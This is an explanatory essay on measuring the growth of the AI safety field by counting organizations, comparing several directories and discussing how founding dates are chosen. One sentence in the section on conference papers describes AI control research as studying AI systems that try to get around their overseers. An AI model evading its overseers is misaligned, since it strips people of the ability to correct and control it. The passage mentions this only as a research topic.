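# Founding and Closure Dates of AI Safety Organizations as a Measure of the Field's Growth

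## What a count of organizations measures

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and advocacy that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. The earliest organization in the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which three people founded on 27 July 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By 2025 there were more than a hundred organizations. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists about 70 that do technical research and nearly 50 that work on policy, governance or advocacy, with a handful in both groups. Counting how many organizations existed each year, based on their founding and closure dates, gives a rough history of the field's growth.

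Statistical offices keep this kind of record for ordinary businesses and call it business demography. According to Eurostat's *Glossary:Business demography* (2021), it covers the active population of enterprises, their births, their survival for up to five years, and their deaths. A count of AI safety organizations uses the same method, but no official register lists them, so somebody has to find them one at a time. McAleese searched for them with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, and then visited their websites to estimate how many staff they had.

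### AI safety work and who does it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. This definition applies to systems and doesn't fully settle which organizations count as AI safety organizations, since almost everyone who works with AI would prefer it not to cause harm.

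In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found no consensus on where the field's boundary lies. On what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, so the field includes work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation. On the narrower Catastrophic Conception, the field deals mainly or only with catastrophic risks from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad conception, but much of their evidence is that researchers and organizations in the field use the narrow one in what they say and do.

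The choice of definition affects the count, because the broad version would include much of what is usually called AI ethics, which has its own institutes and founding dates. McAleese's lists fall between the broad and narrow versions. McAleese's stated aim was to find organizations that focus on, or contribute significantly to, the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks), together with governance and advocacy groups. Yet the lists also include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work largely on AI's present effects on society. In the published counts, AI safety work roughly means research, policy work or advocacy that aims to prevent harm from AI, chiefly from advanced systems. Building more capable AI does not qualify by itself, but a company that builds it can qualify through its safety researchers.

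Four kinds of organization do this work. The Center for AI Safety, which started in San Francisco in 2022, is a nonprofit that does research and advocacy. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is an academic center founded in 2016 at the University of California, Berkeley. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021, is a company that sells access to its Claude models and also employs a large group of safety researchers. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is a government institute, which ministers launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The evidence for a founding date depends on the kind of organization. A company leaves a registration document, while a government institute may first appear in a minister's speech and an academic center on a university web page.

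### Stock, foundings, cohorts and exits

The *stock* is the number of organizations active at a given time. *Foundings per year* is the number that began in a given year, and a *cohort* is all the organizations that began in the same year. The *exit rate* is the number of closures in a period divided by the organization-years observed in that period. An organization that exists for one year contributes one organization-year.

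An invented field of five organizations, A to E, shows how these are related over six years. To keep the arithmetic simple, organizations open only on 1 January and close only on 31 December, and the stock is counted that night, after any closures.

| Year | Begin | End | Foundings | Closures | Stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | – | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | C, D | – | 2 | 0 | 4 |
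| 4 | – | B | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | E | D | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Each figure in the last column follows from the one above it:

stock this year = stock last year + foundings this year − closures this year

In year 4, for instance, 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. In year 5 the sum is 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, so the stock does not change even though one organization opened and another closed. A reader who saw only the last column would think years 5 and 6 were equally quiet.

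The year 3 cohort consists of C and D, and one of the two survives at the end of year 6. The year 5 cohort is E alone, which also survives, but E has had only two years in which to close. A fair comparison of cohorts therefore requires measuring their survival at the same age.

For the exit rate, A contributes six organization-years, B four, C four, D three and E two, for a total of 19. Two closures in 19 organization-years give an exit rate of about 10.5% a year. If every opening and closure had instead fallen in the middle of the year, the same five histories would total only 15.5 organization-years, and the exit rate would be about 12.9%. In a field this small, the convention for assigning dates within a year changes the exit rate by more than two percentage points.

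The stock also depends on a convention. INE (2025), Spain's national statistics institute, reported a stock of 3,503,285 enterprises for 2023, counting every enterprise that was active for any part of the year. Under that rule, the invented field's stock would be 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 3, because B still counts in year 4 and D in year 5. The identity must then subtract the previous year's closures, because the current year's are still in the total. Two lists of the same organizations can therefore give different stocks without either containing a mistake.

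Official business figures also show that a small change in the number of organizations can hide many openings and closures. The European Union had more than 33 million active enterprises in 2023, according to Eurostat data reported by Euronews (2025). During that year 3.5 million opened and 2.8 million closed, a birth rate of 10.5% and a death rate of 8.5%, so the total grew by about 2%. By contrast, McAleese's table of technical AI safety organizations has 15 foundings and three closures in 2024. It goes back to 2000 but lists no other closures. Either AI safety organizations are unusually durable or the table, made in 2025, omits some that closed earlier, an error called survivorship bias.

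### Why count organizations at all

An alternative is to count people, usually in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, so two people working half-time make one FTE. National accountants calculate FTEs by dividing total hours worked by the average annual hours of a full-time job, the formula given in the UN Statistics Division's *Glossary of the 1993 SNA*. Nobody has data on hours worked in AI safety. McAleese instead estimated each organization's FTEs from its website and, for the non-technical ones, guessed what share of the staff worked on AI safety.

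These staff estimates can be far off. A researcher at CHAI told McAleese that the center had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed in the table. Another commenter, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 FTEs listed for the centre did work relevant to the most advanced AI. Errors of that size would distort a total of staff but not a count of organizations, which includes CHAI once regardless of its size.

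Past staff numbers are even harder to find, because websites list current staff and few organizations publish how many people they employed in 2014. McAleese estimated the earlier years with a model of how staff numbers grow after a founding, but a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post pointed out that such a model is inaccurate for organizations that expand quickly and then level off. A founding date usually stays on the public record, in a registration, a press release or an "about" page, so a researcher can collect it years later without sending anyone a questionnaire. When the exact day is missing, the *Timeline of AI safety* estimates it from the history of the organization's website or from other public announcements. Researchers can therefore cover the whole period since 2000, including years when nobody was trying to measure the field.

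Founding dates can also be compared with events, such as OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. McAleese's technical table has 3 foundings in 2020, 9 in 2021, 14 in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. Only a month of 2022 remained after the release, so most of that year's 14 foundings probably came before it, and the rise from 3 to 14 owes little to the public attention that followed. This comparison is rough, because the dates give only the year and the list has gaps, but it would be impossible with only an estimate of today's workforce. McAleese's main figure, growth of 24% a year in the number of technical organizations, is based on the same dates.

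### What the count leaves out

Every organization adds one to the count, whatever its size. In McAleese's technical table, Orthogonal has 1 FTE, Anthropic 40 and the AI Security Institute 50. The 21 smallest entries, each with three FTEs or fewer, have 48 in total, fewer than the institute alone. A count would nevertheless show far more growth from the founding of those 21 groups than from the founding of the institute.

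Money varies even more. A contractor who spent several weeks in the spring of 2026 mapping the field for MATS, a research training program, published some impressions as *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026). They describe Safe Superintelligence, a company that had raised $3 billion in two years and had an estimated 50 employees, and also the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions with no staff and almost no budget. Each counts once. (McAleese gives the association 10 FTEs, a further sign of how soft the staff figures are.)

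The stock also doesn't measure whether an organization achieves anything. The contractor found many websites that had a statement of the problem and a contact address but seemed abandoned. The contractor later heard that one of these organizations might be working quietly. Outsiders can't easily tell a dead project from a discreet one, and a compiler who lists both gives each the same weight as a laboratory that publishes every month.

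The largest omission is probably people who do AI safety work outside AI safety organizations. For example, the figures leave out someone who calls themselves a language-model researcher and spends half the week on alignment methods (ways of making a system pursue the goals its developers intend). The CHAI researcher's main objection to McAleese's post was that it counts only people at AI safety organizations, while many others, especially in universities, do the same work without the label. Some employees of AI safety organizations do other things, which causes an overcount, but the researcher expected the undercount to be larger. McAleese accepted the point.

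This objection applies more to a total of staff than to a series of founding dates, provided that nobody reads the series as a measure of total effort. But it does limit what a change in the stock can mean. If every large AI company doubled its safety team next year, the field would grow considerably but the stock would stay the same. The stock can also grow when the field barely changes. In September 2023 the nonprofit Ought turned its research assistant, Elicit, into a separate company and transferred most of its staff there. A list with a row for each would gain an organization that year, though hardly anyone had started new work. To avoid this in business statistics, Eurostat counts a birth only if it involves new production factors, in particular new jobs, and excludes spin-offs, mergers and dormant firms that revive within two years. Compilers of AI safety lists have no such common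 rule.

They therefore have to make four decisions themselves, and every count depends on those decisions. First, they must decide which organizations to include. A university institute with a few staff working on advanced AI and many on other subjects could reasonably be counted or left out. Second, they must choose a start date, since an organization can begin in more than one sense. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates the founding of OpenAI to 2015, while McAleese dates it to 2016. Third, they must choose an end date, which raises the same difficulty. McAleese's technical table lists MIRI as closing in 2024, while the non-technical table lists it as starting that year as an advocacy group. Fourth, they must decide how to treat missing records. McAleese's non-technical table has no column for closures, which could mean that none of those organizations has closed or that nobody checked.

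## Which organizations get onto the lists

At least five lists cover much of the field, and their makers used different criteria for inclusion. Three have public totals. One has 152 organizations, another has 312 entries, and McAleese's two tables together have 108 organizations, counting once the six that appear in both.

The oldest list is AI Watch, a website that Issa Rice began building on 23 October 2017 to track who works on AI safety and where. A month earlier, Søren Elverlin had drawn a pictorial map of the AI safety community. Elverlin now leads AISafety.com, which is meant to help people find organizations, courses and reading. The site's map first appeared in 2023, and *Map of AI Safety v2* (Robertson, 2025) announced a redesigned version in April 2025.

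For *AI Civil Society Database*, Bernholz and Blake built a spreadsheet at Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab to test their suspicion that a small, closely connected group of people was behind hundreds of new organizations for "safe" or "trustworthy" AI. They did most of the research between July and November 2023. McAleese made the tables in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* to measure growth. The contractor who mapped the field for MATS in spring 2026 tried to find every organization and estimate its headcount and annual spending. MATS owns that dataset and planned to publish the results in a formal report later in 2026.

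| List | Maker and purpose | What gets in | Unit | Dates | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | Issa Rice; a record of who works where | Stated interest in AI safety, with no firm criteria | A person's position at an organization | Start and end of each position, with many gaps | Occasional data updates; 152 organizations in the copy of 21 May 2023 |
| AISafety.com map | A small nonprofit; a guide to the field | In the original version, a goal of reducing existential risk, some output and current activity | Organization, program, publication or person | None | Continual; 312 entries on 25 March 2026 |
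| Stanford database | Bernholz and Blake; research on ties between organizations | A claim to make AI safe, responsible, trustworthy or ethical | Organization | Not stated | Continual; copies by email |
| McAleese's tables | Stephen McAleese; measuring growth | A focus on, or significant contribution to, advanced AI safety | Organization, research group or person | Founding year; closure year in one table | Version of September 2025 |
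| MATS census | A contractor; headcount and spending | Any organization working on AI safety | Organization | Not stated | Snapshot from spring 2026 |

Among the lists whose fields are public, only McAleese's gives each organization a founding year. AI Watch gives dates for people's jobs, but too many are missing to estimate when an organization first had staff (from the earliest start date) or when the last of them left (from the latest end date). Of the 7,982 positions in the copy that Rice last updated in May 2023, 15% have no start date and 73% have no end date. Some of the people without end dates were presumably still in their jobs, but they can't be told apart from those who had left.

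The AISafety.com map is a *live list*, a directory that its editors overwrite as they update it, so today's version doesn't show what it contained in 2024. A copy saved on a known day is a *dated list*, which other people can check later. Rice keeps AI Watch's data in a public Git repository, which stores earlier versions, so dated copies should be recoverable. Bernholz and Blake update their spreadsheet continually and ask anyone who cites it to give the download date.

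### Rules for inclusion

The strictest written rule comes from the original AISafety.com map. Under the criteria in *AI Safety World*, an entry must have the goal of reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. It must also still be active and have produced at least one output, such as a research paper or a piece of infrastructure. The editors could make exceptions for new groups, especially training programs, whose founders had a good record.

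These conditions affect what the map shows about the field's history as well as its present size. The output condition can keep an organization off the map for its first months. The activity condition removes an organization when it stops working, so a map that followed the rule perfectly would list only organizations that are still active. The redesign partly addresses this. *Map of AI Safety v2* describes a "graveyard" for discontinued projects, but some groups that other lists record as closed still appear among the ordinary entries.

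Rice wrote that AI Watch had no firm criteria, only best guesses. To add an organization, Rice looked for an explicit statement of interest in AI safety, preferably with some output, or a claim by someone with such an interest that the organization's work was relevant. If an organization dealt with global catastrophic risks in general, or was trying to build artificial general intelligence, Rice tried to add only the people who worked on safety, but added everyone when unable to identify them. This is probably why the 2023 copy lists 326 people under OpenAI and 178 under MIRI, which worked only on AI safety.

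Rice also meant to leave out funders, because another website covered donations, but the 2023 copy lists Open Philanthropy as an employer of several people. It also lists Smith College and the Australian National University, because researchers in the database worked there. The total of 152 therefore probably includes ordinary universities and isn't directly comparable with McAleese's 108.

Bernholz and Blake relied on what organizations claim about themselves. Their rule covers much of what most people would call AI ethics, and organizations can easily adopt or drop the labels it depends on. They did explain, in a "Decision Rules" column, how they treated websites in other languages, organizations in China and Russia, and effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which many AI safety groups came. McAleese's post had no such explanation, and McAleese stated the rule only after a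 reader asked.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute are in McAleese's non-technical table but not on the AISafety.com map, as one would expect from a rule about existential risk. But the map includes xAI and DeepSeek, two companies that build advanced models and that, according to the MATS contractor, had almost no safety staff. A newcomer to the field would want to know about both companies, but someone counting AI safety organizations would have good reason to leave them out.

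### What is on the AISafety.com map

On 25 March 2026 the map had 312 entries in 16 categories. Fifty-one entries have more than one category, and the table below puts each under the first one listed.

| Category | Entries |
|---|---|
| Training and education | 40 |
| Empirical research | 34 |
| Funding | 33 |
| Governance | 31 |
| Research support | 25 |
| Conceptual research | 23 |
| Blog | 20 |
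| Strategy | 19 |
| Advocacy | 16 |
| Resource | 15 |
| Career support | 12 |
| Video | 12 |
| Capabilities research | 9 |
| Newsletter | 9 |
| Forecasting | 8 |
| Podcast | 6 |
| **Total** | **312** |

Blogs, newsletters, podcasts and video channels make up 47 of the entries. Another 33 are listed under funding and 40 under training, which consists mostly of courses and fellowships. These three groups total 120 entries, or 38% of the map. The resources include a chatbot, two discussion forums and a set of flashcards for memorizing the organizations on the map.

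The map doesn't list staff numbers, so anyone who wants to keep only organizations with staff has to judge from one-sentence descriptions. A narrow count would keep the seven categories that cover research, policy and advocacy (advocacy, capabilities research, conceptual research, empirical research, forecasting, governance and strategy). Of their 140 entries, four are individual researchers and seven are things like a wiki, a workshop or a long document published online. Removing those eleven leaves 129, about two fifths of the map. This count is still slightly too high because it includes the China AI Safety and Development Association, which has no staff.

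The narrow version also leaves out real employers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the field, and BlueDot Impact runs its standard introductory courses. The four remaining categories, which cover support, funding and training, have 110 entries. At least 26 of these are articles, directories or programs belonging to another organization, and adding the other 84 brings the total to 213. The same map therefore gives a count of roughly 130 or roughly 210, both far below 312, depending on whether funders, trainers and support services are considered part of the field.

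Dropping programs and media from the count also drops organizations that are listed only through them. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours has four entries on the map (a job board, an article, a podcast and a video channel) but none for the organization itself. Kairos runs three of the listed training programs and has no entry of its own either. Counting every entry would instead count 80,000 Hours four times and Kairos three times. A compiler has to trace each program or media entry to its parent organization and count that organization once.

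Some repetition is deliberate. Under the original criteria, an organization that ran a training program or media channel could be listed more than once only if its other activities were notable. The Center on Long-Term Risk, for example, has separate entries for its research, its fund and its fellowship. Separate entries help someone looking for a fellowship, but counting each one would overstate the number of organizations by two.

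### How McAleese searched, and what readers found missing

McAleese found organizations through Google and Gemini Deep Research, then checked their websites manually. This check can reveal that Gemini invented or misdescribed an organization, but it can't reveal organizations that both searches missed.

McAleese also thanked Ryan Kidd of MATS for sharing data on AI safety organizations. MATS later paid for a census, so the census and McAleese's list may share some source data. If they agree, that would be weaker evidence that they are complete than agreement between lists compiled independently.

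The post's text gives totals of 70 technical and 49 non-technical organizations, but its tables have 69 and 45 rows. Those 114 rows cover 108 organizations because six appear in both tables: Epoch AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, MIRI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Safety.

McAleese also used a fairly loose definition of an organization. Thirteen of the 69 technical rows are named after one researcher, usually a professor with a research group. Two of them, Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, have one FTE each. Removing the thirteen cuts foundings in 2022 from 14 to 10 and the stock in September 2025 by a fifth, from 66 to 53. It has less effect on growth since the end of 2019, which is about fivefold with them (from 13 to 66) and nearly sixfold without them (from 9 to 53). Some other inclusion rules would affect growth more. Government institutes, for example, hardly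 existed before 2023, so including them would add almost all of their foundings at the end of the period.

Of the 69 rows in the technical table, 48 have a counterpart on the March 2026 map. Ten of the other 21 are professors' groups, and several are companies, including Lakera and Virtue AI. Nine of the map's 34 empirical research entries and 13 of its 31 governance entries are missing from both of McAleese's tables. Some of these may have been too new for a list made in September 2025.

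Other organizations were missed or left out, and not all of them were small. The MATS contractor found that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, had 34 employees and probably more than $20 million a year. McAleese's estimates put only four of the 45 non-technical organizations at 25 FTEs or more, counting the European AI Office, GovAI, the Leverhulme Centre and the AI Security Institute, so Americans for Responsible Innovation would have been among the largest in the table.

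Readers also noticed a geographical pattern. The CHAI researcher wrote that the technical table was missing many Chinese groups, including some that explicitly call their work AI safety, and suggested going through Chinese research institutes. The table has one clearly Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University. Another reader was surprised not to see the Australian lobbying organization Good Ancestors, the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, or Pour Demain. McAleese answered that none had come up in the search and promised to add them. The published table still omits all three, though the first two are on the AISafety.com map. Searches in English probably favor American or British organizations that other English-language websites already mention.

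The CHAI researcher added in a second comment that some people outside AI safety organizations may work on safety more or less full-time. The suggested fix was to describe the total as the number of people working at AI safety organizations, and McAleese considered adding an "other" category. An "other" category could improve an estimate of staff, but it wouldn't help a count of organizations because the category would have no founding date.

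Broad institutes cause the opposite error, an overcount. The reader from the Leverhulme Centre thought the table counted too many of the Centre's staff and expected the same to be true of the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that some estimates may have been too high and that the Leverhulme figure could come down. The reader also saw no reason to list Google DeepMind among the non-technical organizations but leave out the other leading AI companies. McAleese agreed to add more of them, and the table now includes OpenAI but not Anthropic or xAI.

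Readers commonly correct lists of AI safety organizations. After comments on an earlier version in 2022, McAleese removed the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative from the non-technical organizations and moved GoodAI to the technical ones. Such corrections are likely to improve a list posted on a forum, but they do so fastest for organizations that the forum's readers know.

### Dormant websites, shared people and partial organizations

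The MATS contractor had more time than McAleese but ran into problems that more searching couldn't solve. One was that some websites seemed abandoned, and many of these looked as if someone had made them in an enthusiastic weekend. The contractor gave Legal Safety Lab as an example. The Alliance for Secure AI Action had a similar website, with a call to action and republished news, but it kept publishing, had nine staff and launched an advertising campaign with a six-figure budget in 2025. Each organization has one entry under advocacy on the March 2026 map.

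A compiler could require each organization to have a named member of staff and some dated output from the past year. This would remove many abandoned websites, but also any organization that prefers not to publish. Safe Superintelligence would be a hard case. The contractor found that its whole public output was a 217-word statement and a link for job applicants, but it would be odd to exclude a company with billions of dollars for publishing so little.

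Some people also appear at more than one organization. The contractor noticed one person in a senior position at four companies and learned that this was an investor who had funded many safety organizations and often took a leadership or advisory role in them. Adding up the staff pages would count that person four times, and the four companies may not be four separate efforts. Bernholz and Blake suspected that the field had an unusual number of "hybrids", organizations with several legal forms and names that share founders, funders or employees. If they are right, some of the growth in the number of names reflects how founders choose to structure their organizations.

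AI Watch links people to organizations. Rice's 2023 copy lists 167 people with positions at two or more organizations, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who has nine. These positions include past jobs, and so many end dates are missing that it is hard to tell who changed employers and who had two at once.

Charities that work on several causes are even harder to classify. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helps Coefficient Giving administer grants, manages research expenses for 26 research groups and pays living stipends to some researchers, but part of this work concerns risks other than AI. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, also covers biosecurity, climate and global health. According to the estimates the contractor had, 10–25% of its money and effort goes to people working on AI risk. A compiler can count Non-Trivial as one organization, leave it out,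 or count it as 10–25% of an organization. The fraction is the most accurate option for measuring budgets, but it makes little sense for counting foundings because each founding is a single event.

The contractor expected such cases to become far more common. Under a rule that admits an organization as soon as it does some AI safety work, an old charity that starts an AI program would add to the count even though nobody had founded a new organization. If the compiler then entered the charity's original founding year, the growth would appear decades too early. For RAND, an American research organization that dates from the 1940s, the AISafety.com map lists only the division that works on global and emerging risks. That is probably the best solution where a distinct unit exists, but where a few employees spend part of the week on AI, there may be no founding date to record.

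### Safety research from outside the listed organizations

A better list could fix all these problems by including, merging or removing organizations, but it would still leave out safety work done elsewhere. Data from academic conferences give a partial measure of that work. Researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. It identified 2,328 AI safety papers. The annual count rose from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025, and had already reached 999 in 2026 before NeurIPS took place. Safety papers' share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

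The researchers then used the full text of the safety papers to look for connections to a safety organization, training program or funder. They searched each paper's opening page and acknowledgments for names from a list they had compiled, and a language model checked whether each match was a real affiliation or credit. They found a connection in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. The number of connected papers grew thirtyfold, but their share fell from 56% to 16% because the number of papers with no connection rose from 4 to 804.

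The 2019 share is very uncertain because it is based on only nine papers, so one paper more or less would change it by 11 percentage points. The 2026 share is a lower bound because the search could miss credits deep in an appendix and relied on another list of organizations, which may have had gaps. If that list was slow to add new groups, some of the fall in the share is an artifact of the list.

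Counting only papers at these conferences also understates the organizations' share of safety research, because many of them publish reports and blog posts that never go to a conference. Redwood Research, for example, specializes in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they try to get around their overseers, but only 9 of the 2,328 papers are on that topic. The organizations therefore probably produce more than 16% of all safety research. But only a very large number of missed connections could explain 804 papers, so most of the growth at these conferences almost certainly came from people outside the tracked groups.

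An inclusion rule can also remove important contributors. The researchers assigned each connected paper to the organization that seemed to have led the work. MATS had the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, with 46, and Google DeepMind, with 42. The AISafety.com map lists MATS under training and education, so a compiler who left out that category would exclude the organization with the most papers. Mila has no entry of its own on the map or in McAleese's tables, although both include David Krueger's group, which is now based there. Mila's total is somewhat inflated because the researchers were more lenient in assigning papers to universities and institutes than to companies. Even so, a large general institute can produce as much safety research as a dedicated organization and still be missing from the lists.

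The stock of organizations has therefore become a less complete measure of research activity over time. The stock in McAleese's technical table grew about fivefold after 2019, while safety papers at the three conferences increased more than eightyfold over about the same period. The two rates needn't match, because one organization can publish dozens of papers a year. But if organizations had produced most of the additional papers, the connected share would have stayed high.

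A better list would recover some of the missing work, particularly from China and from professors' groups, but probably not most of it. Many of the 804 unconnected papers likely come from ordinary university departments and company laboratories whose researchers took up safety topics without founding an organization, so founding dates can't show when they began.

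## When a nonprofit, company or research group begins

Once an organization is on the list, the compiler has to give it a start year. Most organizations go through about six events before they are fully working: someone has the idea, the first money arrives, a founder registers a legal entity, the founders announce the organization, the first staff start work, and the first paper or other output appears. These events can take a few weeks or several years, and their order varies. Some founders work unpaid for months before any money arrives, and some groups have staff and a website long before they have a legal entity.

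Three of these events are the most practical to use as founding dates. The *registration date* is the day a legal entity comes into existence, or the day a university or government formally sets up the unit. The *announcement date* is the day someone first makes the organization public, and the *operating date* is the day it first has staff doing its work. The other three are harder to use because ideas seldom leave a dated record, the first grant may go to a founder personally, and compilers can disagree about whether a blog post counts as output.

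Organization theorists faced the same problem with ordinary businesses. In 1988 Katz and Gartner proposed that a group must have four properties to count as an organization. Intentionality is the founders' aim of creating an organization, which they show by having an idea for one. Resources are the people, money and equipment. A boundary is whatever separates the organization from its surroundings, such as the legal form it gets by registering. Exchange means its dealings with outsiders, and a published report or a paying customer is evidence of it.

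Katz and Gartner pointed out that the four properties may not become visible at the same time, so no single event is the true founding, and the date depends heavily on which property the researcher looks for. A registered company with no staff has a boundary but few resources, while three volunteers writing a report together have intentionality and some resources but perhaps no boundary. Requiring all four properties and using the date when the last one appeared is also a convention, and it needs more evidence than most small groups leave behind.

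The choice also affects which organizations a compiler notices. Brush, Manolova and Edelman (2008), in *Properties of emerging organizations*, followed people who were trying to start businesses and tested how each property affected their chances of continuing. In similar data on 203 would-be founders in Norway from 1996 to 1999, those who had done more of the work of organizing were more likely to keep going. A compiler who dates organizations from the idea would therefore include many attempts that soon fail. Most of those attempts would be missing if the compiler used the first paper instead, so the same field would show fewer foundings and a lower exit rate.

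### Three launches

The *Timeline of AI safety* dates OpenAI to 2015 and McAleese dates it to 2016, and there are enough records of its start to explain the difference. In *My path to OpenAI*, Greg Brockman recalls a call in June 2015 in which Sam Altman, another founder, said a plan for an AI lab was going ahead. About a month later Altman hosted a dinner for Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and several other researchers. Brockman volunteered to work on the project full-time and started the next day. OpenAI therefore had one person working on it from that summer, though his job was to set up the lab and find people for it.

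A lawyer filed OpenAI's certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015. A copy is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry. The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December, the date of the launch post cited in Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI — Legal Structure* (2026). The California form gives 7 January 2016 as the date OpenAI first received assets. The journalist Keach Hagey puts the founding in January 2016, in Brockman's apartment, according to the summary of a podcast episode on Audioboom.

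The registration and the first assets are only thirty days apart, but they fall in different calendar years. OpenAI began in 2015 by its registration and announcement dates, and in 2016 by its operating date. Under a strict reading of Katz and Gartner it also began in 2016, because it had no assets of its own until then. McAleese's 2016 is therefore defensible, but *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* doesn't specify which event the founding years refer to, so it could also be a mistake. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* contains a mistake of this kind. It describes OpenAI as having "just incorporated" when it applied for tax exemption in 2016, almost nine months after the certificate.

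McAleese's technical table lists no foundings in 2015 and five in 2016. Moving OpenAI from 2016 to 2015 would raise the stock at the end of 2015 from five to six, or 20%, without changing the stock in any later year.

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety legislation, is in neither of McAleese's tables. Jason Green-Lowe, who was its legislative director and later ran it, wrote that it launched in June 2023 with four volunteers. When it introduced itself publicly in August, it had three named officers, funding from private donors and the Lightspeed Grants program, and a draft of the legislation it wanted Congress to pass.

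At least one database has confused the date an organization started work with the date it announced itself. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Policy — Founded Date* (2026) gives June 2023 as the founding date and says the center "announced" itself on the forum LessWrong that month. The center did start work in June, but the post cited is from August.

The center's registration date is less certain. Tax records date its IRS ruling to September 2023, so the corporation must have existed by then. Its federal lobbying registrations have effective dates of 14 July, 1 August and 20 November 2023, but the first doesn't prove that the center existed in July, because an effective date can be earlier than the paperwork. Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying, counts the center's disclosures only from December 2023.

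The center's operating date is June 2023 if volunteers count as staff. If only paid professionals count, it is probably late 2023, since Green-Lowe dates the "first few professional hires" to that winter, though a strict compiler might choose 2024 because the winter runs into the next year. The center reached its full size of ten only in January 2025. Green-Lowe had some reason to stress how late the staff arrived, having written this account in an appeal for donations and used the slow start to show how much a small team had achieved. But the months fit the other records. A rule based on the center's main output would move the date to April 2024, when it published the first edition of its model legislation.

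LawZero, a research nonprofit in Montréal led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, announced its launch on 3 June 2025 and said that it was still assembling a team (LawZero, 2025). On the same day, Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) reported $30 million in backing and a team of more than 15 researchers. At least some of them had very likely started work earlier. Mila, the Montréal institute, had incubated the project, and Bengio traces it to a change of research direction that began in 2023. LawZero probably began operating some weeks or months before the announcement, but an outsider can't tell exactly when a project at Mila became LawZero.

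OpenAI's founders announced it a few weeks before the team began work, while LawZero already had a team when Bengio announced it. Someone compiling founding dates therefore can't convert announcement dates into operating dates by adding or subtracting a fixed interval.

If foundings are spread evenly over the calendar and two events are *g* months apart, with *g* no more than 12, the chance that New Year's Day falls between them is *g*/12. By this rough estimate, choosing one event over the other changes the founding year for about 8% of organizations when the gap is one month, and for half when it is six months. The real share is higher if founders favor launches in December or January, as OpenAI's did, and lower if they favor the middle of the year.

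### Safety teams and professors' groups

Larger errors occur when the listed organization is part of an older one. McAleese lists Google DeepMind in both tables under 2010, the year the company was founded, but the 30 technical and 10 non-technical FTEs listed for it are supposed to be only its safety and governance staff. Those teams are probably several years younger than the company. For Meta, McAleese uses the year of its "superintelligence alignment and safety" team, 2025, rather than the company's, 2004. If Meta were dated the same way as DeepMind, it would be the second-oldest organization in the technical table, after MIRI.

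DeepMind's date has a large effect because so few organizations existed in 2010, the first year on McAleese's graphs. The technical table lists three organizations for 2010 (MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind), so giving DeepMind a later date would cut that year's count by a third. In the non-technical table, DeepMind is the only organization until the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk appears in 2012. Without DeepMind, the count would be zero in 2010 and 2011, and a growth rate measured from 2010 would be undefined.

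A company's safety team is hard to date because companies don't register their teams. A team may begin as one researcher whose colleagues gradually take up the same questions, and get a name and a manager only later. Someone compiling the dates can look for the first job advertisement for safety researchers, the first paper by two or more members, or the first time someone held the title of team lead. These dates might differ by years. Recording a range, such as "2014–2016", is better than using the company's founding year just because it is exact.

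A compiler could date a professor's group from the professor's appointment, first safety paper, first doctoral student or first grant for safety work. McAleese dates Jacob Steinhardt's and David Krueger's groups to 2016, but Steinhardt didn't join the Berkeley faculty until 2019, and Krueger didn't join Cambridge's until 2021. The 2016 dates presumably refer to their early research, before either had a group in the ordinary sense. Krueger's group has since moved from Cambridge to Mila, so a compiler who used appointment dates would also have to decide whether a move counts as a new founding. It shouldn't if the same people continue the same work.

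Two other small research organizations have doubtful dates. McAleese's table lists Truthful AI, a nonprofit led by Owain Evans, under 2016. Evans was then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, and *Truthful AI*, a paper he wrote with several colleagues, did not appear until 2021. The 2016 date probably reflects Evans's career and is several years too early for the nonprofit. The table lists CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, under 2017, which could be the year its line of research began or the year the laboratory did. It cites no launch post, registration or first hire for either organization, so both dates are best treated as unverified.

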